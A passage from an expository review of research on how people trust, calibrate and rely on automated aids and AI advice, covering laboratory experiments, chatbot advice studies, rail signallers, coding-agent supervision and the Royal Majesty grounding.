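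People do not always adjust to an aid's errors. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton gave each of 60 students one of four alarms that were equally good at telling signal from noise. The alarm that sounded least often caught 67% of events and sounded in 3% of other cases, while the one that sounded most often caught 91% and sounded in 15%. Students in all four groups responded to about 97% of alarms, and the groups looked for events on their own equally often.

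The rewards in the task make this reasonable. Students earned three points a second for following a moving box with the mouse, and could earn 100 by switching to another window when the alarm was genuine. If a look took two seconds, they lost six points, so looking was worthwhile even if only 6% of the alarms were genuine. Zuniga and colleagues also attributed the result to how little students lost by looking. An experiment can show whether false alarms make people ignore an alarm only if responding has a real downside.

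### How well people estimate reliability

To adjust to an aid, people need some idea of how often it is right. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (March 2026) examined the calibration of these estimates and their sensitivity, meaning how much higher people's estimates are for a better aid. The study varied how much experience people had with the aid and how noticeable its errors were.

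Even a user who keeps a perfect count can misjudge an aid's accuracy if they have seen few trials or missed some of its errors. If an aid is right 80% of the time, the share of correct answers a user observes will typically differ from 80% by about 13 percentage points after ten trials and by about 4 after 100. But more experience only helps if the user notices the errors. A user who overlooks half of them will settle on an estimate of 90%.

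People can be sensitive to an aid's accuracy and still consistently misjudge it. According to Zhang and colleagues, decision makers often underestimate the accuracy of imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect perfection and give each error too much weight. However, the people who searched aerial images with a 70% reliable aid overestimated its reliability on average.

The timing of an aid's errors also affects how reliable people think it is. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, people using a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision warning trusted the warning less and thought it less reliable if its errors had been recent. Giving recent errors more weight is right when people suspect that an aid is getting worse, but it would be a mistake if the aid's reliability never changed.

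Users who suspect that an aid has become less reliable may have trouble confirming it. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses when 60 people first reported an unannounced loss of reliability. The aid started at 75% or 90% reliability and then either stayed there or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points. A drop from 90% to 85% means about 15 errors in 100 trials instead of 10. A user who counted every error and reported a problem at 13 or more would raise a false alarm about a fifth of the time when reliability had not changed, and would miss about a quarter of the real declines. Failing to notice such a small change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a user is complacent.

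Schuler describes two experiments by Hutchinson and others in which people classified ships with an aid. When the aid's reliability alternated between 55% and 95%, people who started with the good aid quickly cut their use of it when it got worse, while those who started with the poor aid were slower to increase their use when it improved. In the later experiment, people with an aid of constant reliability used it too little at first and adjusted slowly.

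What people hear beforehand can slow the adjustment further. *Don't Let Me Down* gave people high, low or neutral expectations of a collision avoidance system prone to either misses or false alarms. Those with high expectations relied on it too much, and only the neutral group began to adjust to the kind of error the system made. But in a warehouse task by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, false statements about a 75% reliable aid had no effect on either behaviour over two to four days. Experience may eventually outweigh a false description, especially when errors are easy to see.

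### How each recommendation changes trust

In the picture recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, participants answered first by themselves, so the researchers could compare each recommendation with what the person could do unaided. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect, but not by how much. They rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each of 40 trials, and the rating changed as follows:

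| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Correct | Correct | Correct | +1.2 |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

On average, a wrong recommendation lowered trust nearly three times as much as a correct one raised it, so trust would hold steady if the aid were right about 73% of the time.

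Trust can fall more after a failure than it rises after a success even if people don't overreact to failures, because someone who keeps count of a mostly reliable aid's results will change their estimate of its reliability in the same way. But if people were counting, the imbalance should have been larger in the groups with more reliable aids, and reliability made no significant difference to the size of the changes. The groups ended up with different levels of trust (57, 74 and 82) because the more reliable aids had more successes.

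The change in trust in the last row of the table is harder to defend as good judgement. In that row and the fourth, participants started with the right answer and received a wrong recommendation. Their trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points when they accepted the recommendation and by 3.7 when they kept their answer. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the aid was equally wrong in both cases. Participants chose whether to accept the recommendation, so those who did may have differed in other ways, such as having a weaker memory of the picture. But if the effect is real, operators who catch an aid's error before it causes an accident will lose less trust in the aid than they should.

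### Aids that improve or deteriorate

Two experiments from 2024 changed an aid's reliability over 300 trials. Participants decided whether a pattern of squares, shown for 1.2 seconds, was mostly blue or mostly orange. The split was 51 to 49, so they had good reason to want help. The aid gave its answer before the pattern appeared. Participants knew its accuracy might vary, but they never learned whether they or the aid had been right.

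In the first experiment, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points for 53 people, and fell from 100% to 50% for 45 others. Trust fell in both groups, though with some delay in the group whose aid got worse. In the group whose aid improved, trust did not recover even in the last 50 trials, when the aid was always right.

These participants never switched the aid off, so they could have noticed it improving, but they could only judge it by whether it agreed with them. If a person is right 65% of the time unaided, and their errors are unrelated to the aid's, they will agree with a 50% reliable aid half the time and with a perfect one 65% of the time. A 50-point improvement in reliability would therefore raise agreement by only 15 points.

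Participants may also have dismissed the aid early and stopped paying attention to how well it performed. As in other research, trust followed reliability more closely among people who were more confident in their own ability.

In the second experiment, 49 new participants had an aid that began at 70% and reached 100% in the fourth of six blocks. Their trust rose until that block and then levelled off. This suggests that a poor start does lasting harm, but the experiments compared only two starting points, so they do not show that 70% is the critical level. The second group also joined later and was not part of the same random assignment.

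In both experiments, changes in trust did not match changes in performance. People whose aid improved from 50% got more answers right over time even as they trusted it less, so they were probably still using its advice. People whose aid started at 70% trusted it increasingly, but their accuracy stayed between 80% and 85%. Their aid was perfect in the last three blocks and there were only two possible answers, so they must have overridden it on at least 15% of those trials.

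### The 70% threshold

The choice of 70% came from Wickens and Dixon's (2007) analysis of imperfect aids, the source of a rule of thumb that many researchers now use. They fitted a line relating the benefit of an aid to its reliability, using 35 results from 20 studies that compared people's performance with and without a diagnostic aid. The line crossed zero at about 70% reliability. Above that level, people diagnosed problems better with an aid than alone, and below it they did worse.

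Reliability explained 41% of the variation in benefit, so most of it came from something else. One possible factor is how well people could do the task by hand. A 75% reliable aid could help someone who is right 60% of the time but mislead someone who is right 95% of the time. Wickens and Colcombe place the reliability threshold nearer 75%, and Zhang and colleagues give a range of 70% to 75%.

The threshold also gives misses and false alarms equal weight, and it comes from laboratory tasks, where faults are usually much more common than in real work. Suppose an alarm catches 70% of faults and sounds in 30% of normal cases. If half of all cases are faults, 70% of its alarms are genuine, but if only 1% are faults, about 2% of its alarms are genuine, even though its reliability is still 70%. The threshold is a reasonable summary of the experiments, but it would be a bad specification for an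 alarm where faults are rare, as in a power station.

People often keep using aids that fall below the threshold. Some may not realise how poor the aid is, but it can also be worth using because it frees them for other work. Wickens and Dixon found that people with unreliable aids tended to maintain their performance on the other task at the expense of the task the aid was meant to help with.

Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time by hand, an aid is right 65% of the time, and each error loses 10 points. The expected loss from errors is 2.0 points by hand and 3.5 with the aid, so an operator with nothing else to do should ignore the aid. But if working by hand means neglecting another job and losing 2 points there, the total loss by hand is 4.0 and the aid is the better choice. An experimenter who scores only the aided task would count this choice as misuse. An overloaded operator might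 still rely on the aid too much, because neglecting the other job has immediate consequences and the aid's errors may not.

### How advice affects a decision

*Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* (2021) presents a mathematical model of how people combine automated advice with the evidence they see themselves. Twenty-four participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would come too close to each other, some on their own and others with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Correct advice made them more accurate, while wrong advice made them less accurate and slower.

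The model assumes that evidence for each possible answer builds up over time, and that the person gives whichever answer reaches a threshold first. In the version that fitted the data, advice slows the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer rather than adding to the evidence for the answer it supports.

Suppose that two aircraft are in conflict and that the threshold is 100 units of evidence. Evidence for "conflict" builds up at 50 units a second and evidence for "no conflict" at 30, and advice halves the rate for the answer it opposes. These numbers are invented, but they show how the model works:

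| Advice | Time to reach "conflict" | Time to reach "no conflict" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 s | 3.3 s | Conflict, after 2.0 s |
| Conflict (correct) | 2.0 s | 6.7 s | Conflict, after 2.0 s |
| No conflict (wrong) | 4.0 s | 3.3 s | No conflict, after 3.3 s |

In this model, correct advice does not speed up the right answer. The rates vary from one decision to the next, so the wrong answer can get ahead by chance, and correct advice makes this less likely. Wrong advice slows the right answer, so the person takes longer and is more likely to be wrong. Participants showed the same pattern.

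In this model, people cannot answer from the advice alone, because neither answer reaches the threshold unless they take in some evidence about the aircraft. This limits misuse but does not prevent it, because wrong advice still makes people discount evidence they have seen. The same process might help explain why some students running the simulated life-support system accepted a wrong diagnosis even after opening every reading that contradicted it.

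The participants had only the aircraft to attend to, so they had little reason to ignore them. An operator with two other tasks may well act on an alarm without checking anything else. A model in which every decision requires some evidence from the task would not describe that operator.

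## Advice from AI systems: when people consult it, accept it or reject it

An AI chatbot's advice can be harder to check than the work of a pump controller, which does one job and has a gauge the operator can check it against. The chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, and its accuracy varies from one question to the next, so ten good answers about cooking are poor evidence that its answer about tax law will be right. A wrong answer can also read as fluently as a correct one. People often ask because they don't know the answer themselves, so they may be unable to judge either the advice or their own chance of doing better.

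Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit ignorance when they can ask an AI. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Online text rarely mentions such details, so the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

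In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a later experiment that also measured confidence, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9. When the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

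Someone who had found chatbots good at film trivia had some reason to follow this one. Lee and See would call such trust low in specificity, because it extended from questions the AI could answer to questions it could not. In the first experiment, participants also lost no more by answering wrongly than by declining to answer.

### Scoring good and bad advice separately

The advice in these experiments was nearly always wrong, so the results, like Dzindolet's measure of misuse, cover only the mistake of following wrong advice. Researchers also need to know how often people follow correct advice.

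Many researchers call reliance appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition mixes up two problems. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or they may follow it at about the right rate but on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues define the *reliance level* as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They exclude cases of agreement because these don't show whether the person followed the AI or their own judgment.

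They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it. *Reliance loss* is what this ideal decision-maker would lose if they had to follow the AI as often as the person does. *Discrimination loss* is the rest of the person's loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. Sixty are on familiar topics, where the AI is right 90% of the time, and 40 are on obscure ones, where it is right 40% of the time. Overall, the AI is right on 70 questions and the person on 30. The best policy is to follow the AI only on the familiar topics, which gives 54 + 24 = 78 right answers.

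| Policy | Right answers | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow on the 60 familiar questions | 78 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow | 70 | 30 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Follow on 40 of the familiar questions | 62 | 4 | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Follow on 60 questions at random | 54 | 18 | 28 | 0 | 24 |

Guo and colleagues divide these losses, measured in right answers, by the most anyone could gain from combining the two sources, which here is 78 − 70 = 8. The person who follows the AI at random relies on it at the ideal rate but has the worst score, so telling them to trust it more or less would not solve their problem. Even the best policy accepts 6 wrong answers and rejects 16 correct ones, which the usual definition would count as 22 cases of inappropriate reliance.

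The full calculation requires the person's own answer before they see the advice, and a good account of what they could have known. Many experiments lack one or the other. A rougher test compares the share of correct advice that people follow with the share of wrong advice they follow. If a remedy widens the gap between the two, people have become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, but if both shares fall by about the same amount, they have only become more sceptical.

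### Who asks for advice and who checks it

People usually have to decide whether to consult a chatbot before they can decide whether to accept its advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had 200 people plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before each one, participants rated their confidence in planning it themselves and their confidence in the AI's information, each from 1 to 7. They could then write the plan alone or press a button for advice that GPT-4 had written in advance.

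Participants asked for advice on 81% of the events. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about five, and the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about five. We would expect this pattern if people weigh trust against self-confidence, as operators of the pasteurization plant seemed to do.

Confidence mattered much less once people had the advice. The researchers measured how much people used the advice by how similar their finished plan was to it, on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI raised similarity by only 0.02, and the same increase in self-confidence lowered it by 0.03. Most people who asked for advice stayed close to it, and 53% of their plans had a similarity above 0.8.

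The researchers had removed an important step from each piece of advice. Nothing on the screen drew attention to the gap, as when an alarm stays silent during a fault. People included the missing step in 30% of the plans they wrote without advice and 15% of those they wrote with it. But plans written with advice were more complete overall, covering 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans written without it. Participants could win a bonus for the most complete plan, so using the advice was sensible even though it made this omission more likely.

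People who asked for advice may have differed from those who didn't, so a second experiment with 300 people assigned the advice at random. As before, those who received it wrote more complete plans (56% against 44%) but included fewer of the steps that the advice left out (18% against 25%). The smaller differences suggest that part of the original gap came from who chose to ask, although the advice also omitted more steps this time. GPT-4 scored the plans in both experiments and may have favoured text that resembled its own.

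Receiving advice made people more confident in the AI, despite the missing steps, but the increase did not carry over to a later event they planned alone. Confidence in the AI predicted whether people asked for advice, but not whether they included the steps it had left out. Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned advice but not confidence, so their results do not prove that confidence makes people ask for advice.

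### Payment and feedback

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave participants seven problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short justification.

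The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without the AI solved 46% of the problems. Those with access to it solved 71% when it was set to give correct answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it about half the time, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% overstates how far the AI misled people, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves, and the experimenters did not record what participants would have answered first. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. On these averages, access to the AI would improve results overall if it were right on more than about 36% of the problems.

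The third experiment had 450 participants. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every problem whether they had been right. The others got neither payment nor feedback.

| | Neither | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice, when they asked | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice, when they asked | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Solved the problem when the AI was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
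| Solved the problem when the AI was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the problem without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The gap between how often people followed correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice grew from about 8 points to about 35. People accepted slightly more good advice and rejected over twice as much bad advice, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

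However, their accuracy without the AI also rose by 22 points, probably because they tried harder. Someone who has solved a problem can easily see when the AI's answer is wrong. Payment and feedback may help much less with questions that the user can't work out, such as the colour of a uniform in a film they have never seen.

The improvement also meant that people gained little from the AI's advice. An AI that was right half the time raised accuracy from 42% to 50% among people who had neither payment nor feedback, but people who had both did about equally well with the AI (63%) and without it (64%). This last comparison is rough because each person solved only one problem without the AI.

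Shaw and Nave did not test payment and feedback separately. Feedback may matter more, because it lets people see the AI fail, much as training with failures did for operators of the simulated life-support system. Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment without feedback. In their third experiment, participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and saw a reminder before every question. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% right instead of 11%. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, people who asked for it less would tend to do better, so the improvement could simply reflect lower reliance.

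Under that payment scheme, people had reason to answer only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. Yet people with the AI declined only 8% of the questions, while people without it declined 41%. Payment made people somewhat more careful, but most still treated an answer from the AI as reason enough to respond.

Time pressure might make people worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with unlimited time followed 80% of the correct advice and 75% of the wrong advice. With 30 seconds per problem, they followed 67% and 72%, which would mean they could not usefully tell the two apart, but the change was not statistically significant.

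### Confidence labels

People who cannot judge an answer themselves might still benefit from knowing how sure the AI is. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw the system's advice, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

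The confidence label was well calibrated on eight puzzles, showing high confidence when the answer was correct or low confidence when it was wrong. It was miscalibrated on seven, where this was reversed, and moderate on the other five. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was well calibrated and by 2 when it was miscalibrated.

Fregosi and colleagues expressed each kind of error as odds, so a value of 1 means that people made the error as often as they avoided it:

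| | Calibrated label | Miscalibrated label |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite correct advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Calibrated labels reduced both errors, but participants seem mainly to have followed the labels, accepting more advice when confidence was high and less when it was low, rather than becoming better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Following the labels leads to good choices only when they are informative. Misleading labels did the most harm by making people reject correct advice, an error that experiments on over-reliance can easily miss.

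Every piece of advice had a label, so the experiment can't show whether a miscalibrated label is worse than none. The calibrated and miscalibrated labels also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so the puzzles or their order could account for some of the difference.

### Advice on request or after a first answer

People who see the AI's answer immediately may never form their own. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of holding the advice back. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from Facenet, a face recognition model that was right 92.5% of the time.

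In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately on half the trials and had to press a key to see it on the rest. They asked for it on only 27% of those trials. When they had to ask, they did worse on the pairs that the AI got right and somewhat better on those it got wrong, although the second difference was not significant. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Giving advice only on request therefore seems to have lowered reliance without making people better at telling good advice from bad. Each person saw only 12 pairs that the AI got wrong, so the experiment was poor at detecting changes in how often people followed bad advice.

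Another 77 people always saw the AI's answer, but sometimes saw a rating of how similar the faces were only if they requested it. They requested it more often when the AI was wrong (20% of pairs) than when it was right (12%). But people who requested the rating then also rejected more of the correct advice, and the ratings did not improve overall accuracy.

Kokje and colleagues' third experiment had 86 participants. In one condition, participants answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their answer. They wrongly accepted advice on 0.9% of all trials, compared with 2.1% when the AI's answer appeared at once, and wrongly rejected it on 4.0%, compared with 5.6%. This looks like a clear improvement in telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

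However, the 0.9% leaves out another 1.9% of trials on which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI. These people saw no advice, because there was no disagreement to trigger it. The 2.1% in the other condition includes such shared mistakes. Counting them in both conditions gives a different result:

| | Advice shown at once | Advice shown after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI when it was right | 94% | 96% |
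| Final answer matched the AI when it was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

With this method, people agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and the small gain in overall accuracy was not significant.

It does show that people chose fairly well when they knew about a disagreement. The published percentages imply that they switched to the AI's answer about 59% of the time when it was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong. Their own choices made them right in 68% of the disagreements, compared with 64% if they had always switched. When the person and the AI made the same error, it went unflagged, because no system can find such errors by comparing only these two answers.

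Other results on holding back advice are more encouraging. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes an experiment by Buçinca and others in which people had to answer before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. They accepted wrong advice less often than people who got explanations, and did about as well when the advice was correct. They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, but participants preferred the explanations, which took less effort. In medical diagnosis, Cabitza and others found that doctors who answered first sometimes stuck to their answer too firmly, and sometimes became too trusting after the AI had agreed with them.

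### Explanations

An explanation should help people tell good advice from bad if it contains something they can check. For example, a person who sees that an AI valued a car highly because of its low mileage can check the mileage. But an explanation can also simply raise trust, as Dzindolet and colleagues found when they told people why an aid might err.

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often make an AI system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. In one experiment, heatmaps showed radiologists which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, perhaps because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. In another, offering several kinds of explanation did not significantly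 help people detect wrong advice.

Knowledge of the subject may be more useful. Romeo and Conti report that, in a study by Dikmen and Burns, non-experts relied less on wrong predictions after they were given information about the field. Their review covers only experiments on automation bias or over-reliance, so it provides more evidence on when people accept wrong advice than on when they reject correct advice.

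In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues counted how often advice led people to change a wrong answer to a right one, and how often it led them to do the reverse. They had 200 people judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from a machine-learning classifier. About half of the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the advice. The classifier was 98% accurate in tests, so the researchers altered some of its input to produce clear errors.

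Matschak and colleagues found that explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent abandoned fewer right answers, other things being equal. But they also thought the AI more competent and assigned it more of the responsibility for the decision, and both were associated with abandoning more right answers. Explanations could therefore have opposing effects on whether people followed bad advice. The researchers found no comparable pattern for wrong answers that people corrected.

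The experimenters randomized only the explanations. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility with questionnaires after the task, so people may have rated the AI as competent because they had followed its advice. Participants also never learned which answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that a plausible explanation could come with a wrong valuation.

### What changes with more accurate AI

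The chatbot experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Step 3.5 Flash, and newer models are considerably more accurate. This matters less for Shaw and Nave's experiments, which used hidden instructions to control when GPT-4o was wrong. A newer model with the same instructions would be wrong just as often, although it might justify its wrong answers more convincingly. The greater limitation is that experiments in which the AI errs on half the questions, or nearly all of them, cannot show how people behave when errors are rare.

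Remedies for over-reliance that simply make people rely less on AI become harmful as the AI improves, unless accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one. Suppose people are answering yes-or-no questions and always give the opposite answer when they reject the AI's. A warning makes them reject 20 more of every 100 wrong answers, but also 5 more of every 100 correct ones. If the AI is right half the time, the warning prevents 10 errors per 100 questions and causes 2.5. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the warning prevents 1 and causes 4.75. The warning causes more errors than it prevents once the AI is right more than 80% of the time.

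In the face-matching experiments, which come closest to this situation, people using the AI did about as well as the AI alone. To do clearly better, they would have had to find the AI's few errors without rejecting many of its correct answers. Feedback also helps less when errors are rare, because people may answer dozens of questions without seeing one.

A more accurate model may also make errors that users are less likely to suspect. Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash their film questions. The models often answered the easier questions correctly, but all three gave a wrong answer to the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Someone who had checked the earlier answers and found them correct would have had more reason to accept the wrong one.

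## Evidence from workplaces, vehicles and accident investigations

Field studies and accident reports can show what people do when automation has worked well for years, which experiments where it fails every few minutes cannot. They cover trained people whose mistakes have real consequences, and who have used the same system long enough to form habits. But nobody assigns these people to good or bad automation at random, and researchers rarely know exactly how reliable it is. Accident investigators also see only the cases that ended badly. If nine in ten crews never cross-check their ship's position, then about nine in ten grounded ships will have crews that never cross-checked, even if cross-checking does nothing to prevent groundings.

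### Rail signallers and automatic route setting

Parts of the UK rail network have used Automated Route Setting (ARS) for decades. It sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. A signaller supervises it and can switch it off, block it over a stretch of track, or set a route before ARS does. ARS does not display which route it will set next, so the signaller has to predict this from experience.

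For *Understanding Is Key*, a researcher watched signallers at eight workstations in four control centres for 90 minutes at a time and recorded their activity every five seconds. The 24 observations covered 21 men, all with at least five years' experience of ARS. Afterwards, the men rated their agreement with 19 statements about the system.

| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
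|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |
| Quiet time, such as chatting or reading | 22% | 4% | 66% |

Only one signaller chose to work without ARS, although trust in it was neutral on average and most signallers thought they were more competent than it was. They all agreed it performed well in normal running but not during disruption. By John Lee and Moray's rule, many of them should have switched to manual control. But ARS differs from the pasteurization plant's pump because a signaller can leave nearly all the work to it and still make the few decisions it might get wrong. A signaller who does this uses ARS almost constantly and overrides it often, so the share of time on automatic would be a poor measure of their reliance.

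The researchers compared the signallers who intervened most and least at each workstation. Those who intervened least trusted ARS more and found it more predictable. They were also more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. Ratings of its competence did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical work. One plausible reason is that a signaller who knows what ARS will do with a late train can wait and see, while one who can't predict it may set the route early to be safe.

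But an effect of competence was unlikely to show up among these signallers. They all used the same system, whereas experiments that find an effect of reliability compare automation of different reliability. The signallers also all agreed that the system worked well in normal running, so that opinion could not explain differences in their behaviour.

Comparing 19 statements across three activities (monitoring, intervening and quiet time) also involved 57 tests. If trust were unrelated to behaviour, about three would be significant by chance, but nine were. Some of the differences are therefore probably real, but the comparison of interventions included only 13 people, too few to tell which. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation, intervened far more on one day than on the other, although trains ran smoothly on both. A single afternoon's observation is therefore weak evidence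 that someone intervenes often.

Signallers who monitored automatic route setting (ARS) less did not trust it detectably more. The researchers distinguished active monitoring, in which signallers sat up, from passive monitoring, in which they sat back. Signallers sometimes intervened immediately after a period of passive monitoring, so they must still have been taking in some information. None left the workstation for three minutes or more.

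Signallers with the most quiet time were more likely to find ARS easy to understand and to believe it was right when they were unsure. The researchers see a possible risk of complacency here, but they did not record whether ARS made mistakes or whether interventions helped. Their data therefore cannot show whether the relaxed signallers checked too little or the busy ones intervened too much.

### Paper-mill operators who doubted the screen

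The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff described a clearer case of under-use in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). She studied pulp and paper mills that had moved their operators from the machinery into computerised control rooms. The operators were used to judging the process by how the pulp looked, felt and smelled. Many doubted the figures on their screens and went out to look at the equipment. Some also rejected the automatic controllers.

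These operators had good reason to trust their old skills and little experience on which to base trust in the new system. Checking the equipment in person was sensible at first. It became under-use only if the operators kept doing it after they had enough evidence that the figures were right.

Under-use of this kind leaves few records, because officials don't investigate a mill for making slightly less paper than it could have. Accident reports will therefore make over-reliance look like the more common error, whether or not it is.

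### Coding agents and their experienced users

Usage records include the uneventful cases that accident reports leave out. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic analysed how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Users can approve its actions one by one or let it act without asking. New users chose the second option in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

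These results are compatible because users can supervise an agent either by approving each action or by interrupting it. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt. Users who have approved everything in advance have to watch the agent and step in, much as rail signallers do with ARS.

The figures don't show that experience makes people better supervisors. An interruption may come too late, or may stop the agent from doing something useful. People who still use the agent after hundreds of sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

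### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The next night it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose within about an hour of departure. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. The manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to detect this change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current, and the ship drifted west of its route for the rest of the voyage.

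The receiver chirped for one second and then displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters. The officers knew what these abbreviations meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and its installer had not connected an external alarm. At the console, officers saw a detailed radar map that showed the ship exactly on course.

They seem to have relied on a different alarm, which sounded if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning position by more than 200 metres. It had warned them of GPS trouble on earlier voyages. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and heading, the two positions agreed however far the ship drifted, so the alarm's silence was no evidence that the position was right.

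The captain also had the officers plot the ship's position on a chart every hour. They copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plot could only repeat its error. Several independent checks were available:

| Check | What the officers did |
|---|---|
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | Made no effective comparison with GPS |
| Depth alarm | Left it at 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |
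| First buoy on the route | Took a different buoy on the radar for it, without confirming by eye |
| Second buoy | Did not see it, but told the captain they had |
| Lookouts' reports of unexpected lights and pale water | Acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
| Longer radar range, which would have shown Nantucket | Kept the radar on the shorter range |

The depth alarm alone could have given perhaps 40 minutes' warning. The chief officer testified that he compared GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found the positions about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because a ship drifting at a steady rate would have been about 14 miles off course by then, and the NTSB found no evidence that Loran-C was faulty.

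The second officer, who was on watch when the ship grounded, had joined it less than six weeks earlier. He had falsely reported seeing the second buoy. He said he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and perhaps the radar had failed to pick the buoy up. The captain visited the bridge twice during this watch, but he looked at the same map and plotted positions, and the false report gave him another reason to believe them.

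The cruise line had not bought the autopilot manufacturer's formal training. New officers learned on the job, and nobody tested what they knew about the system. The manufacturer's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. The NTSB named the officers' "overreliance" as part of the probable cause, together with poor training, deficiencies in the equipment and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course.

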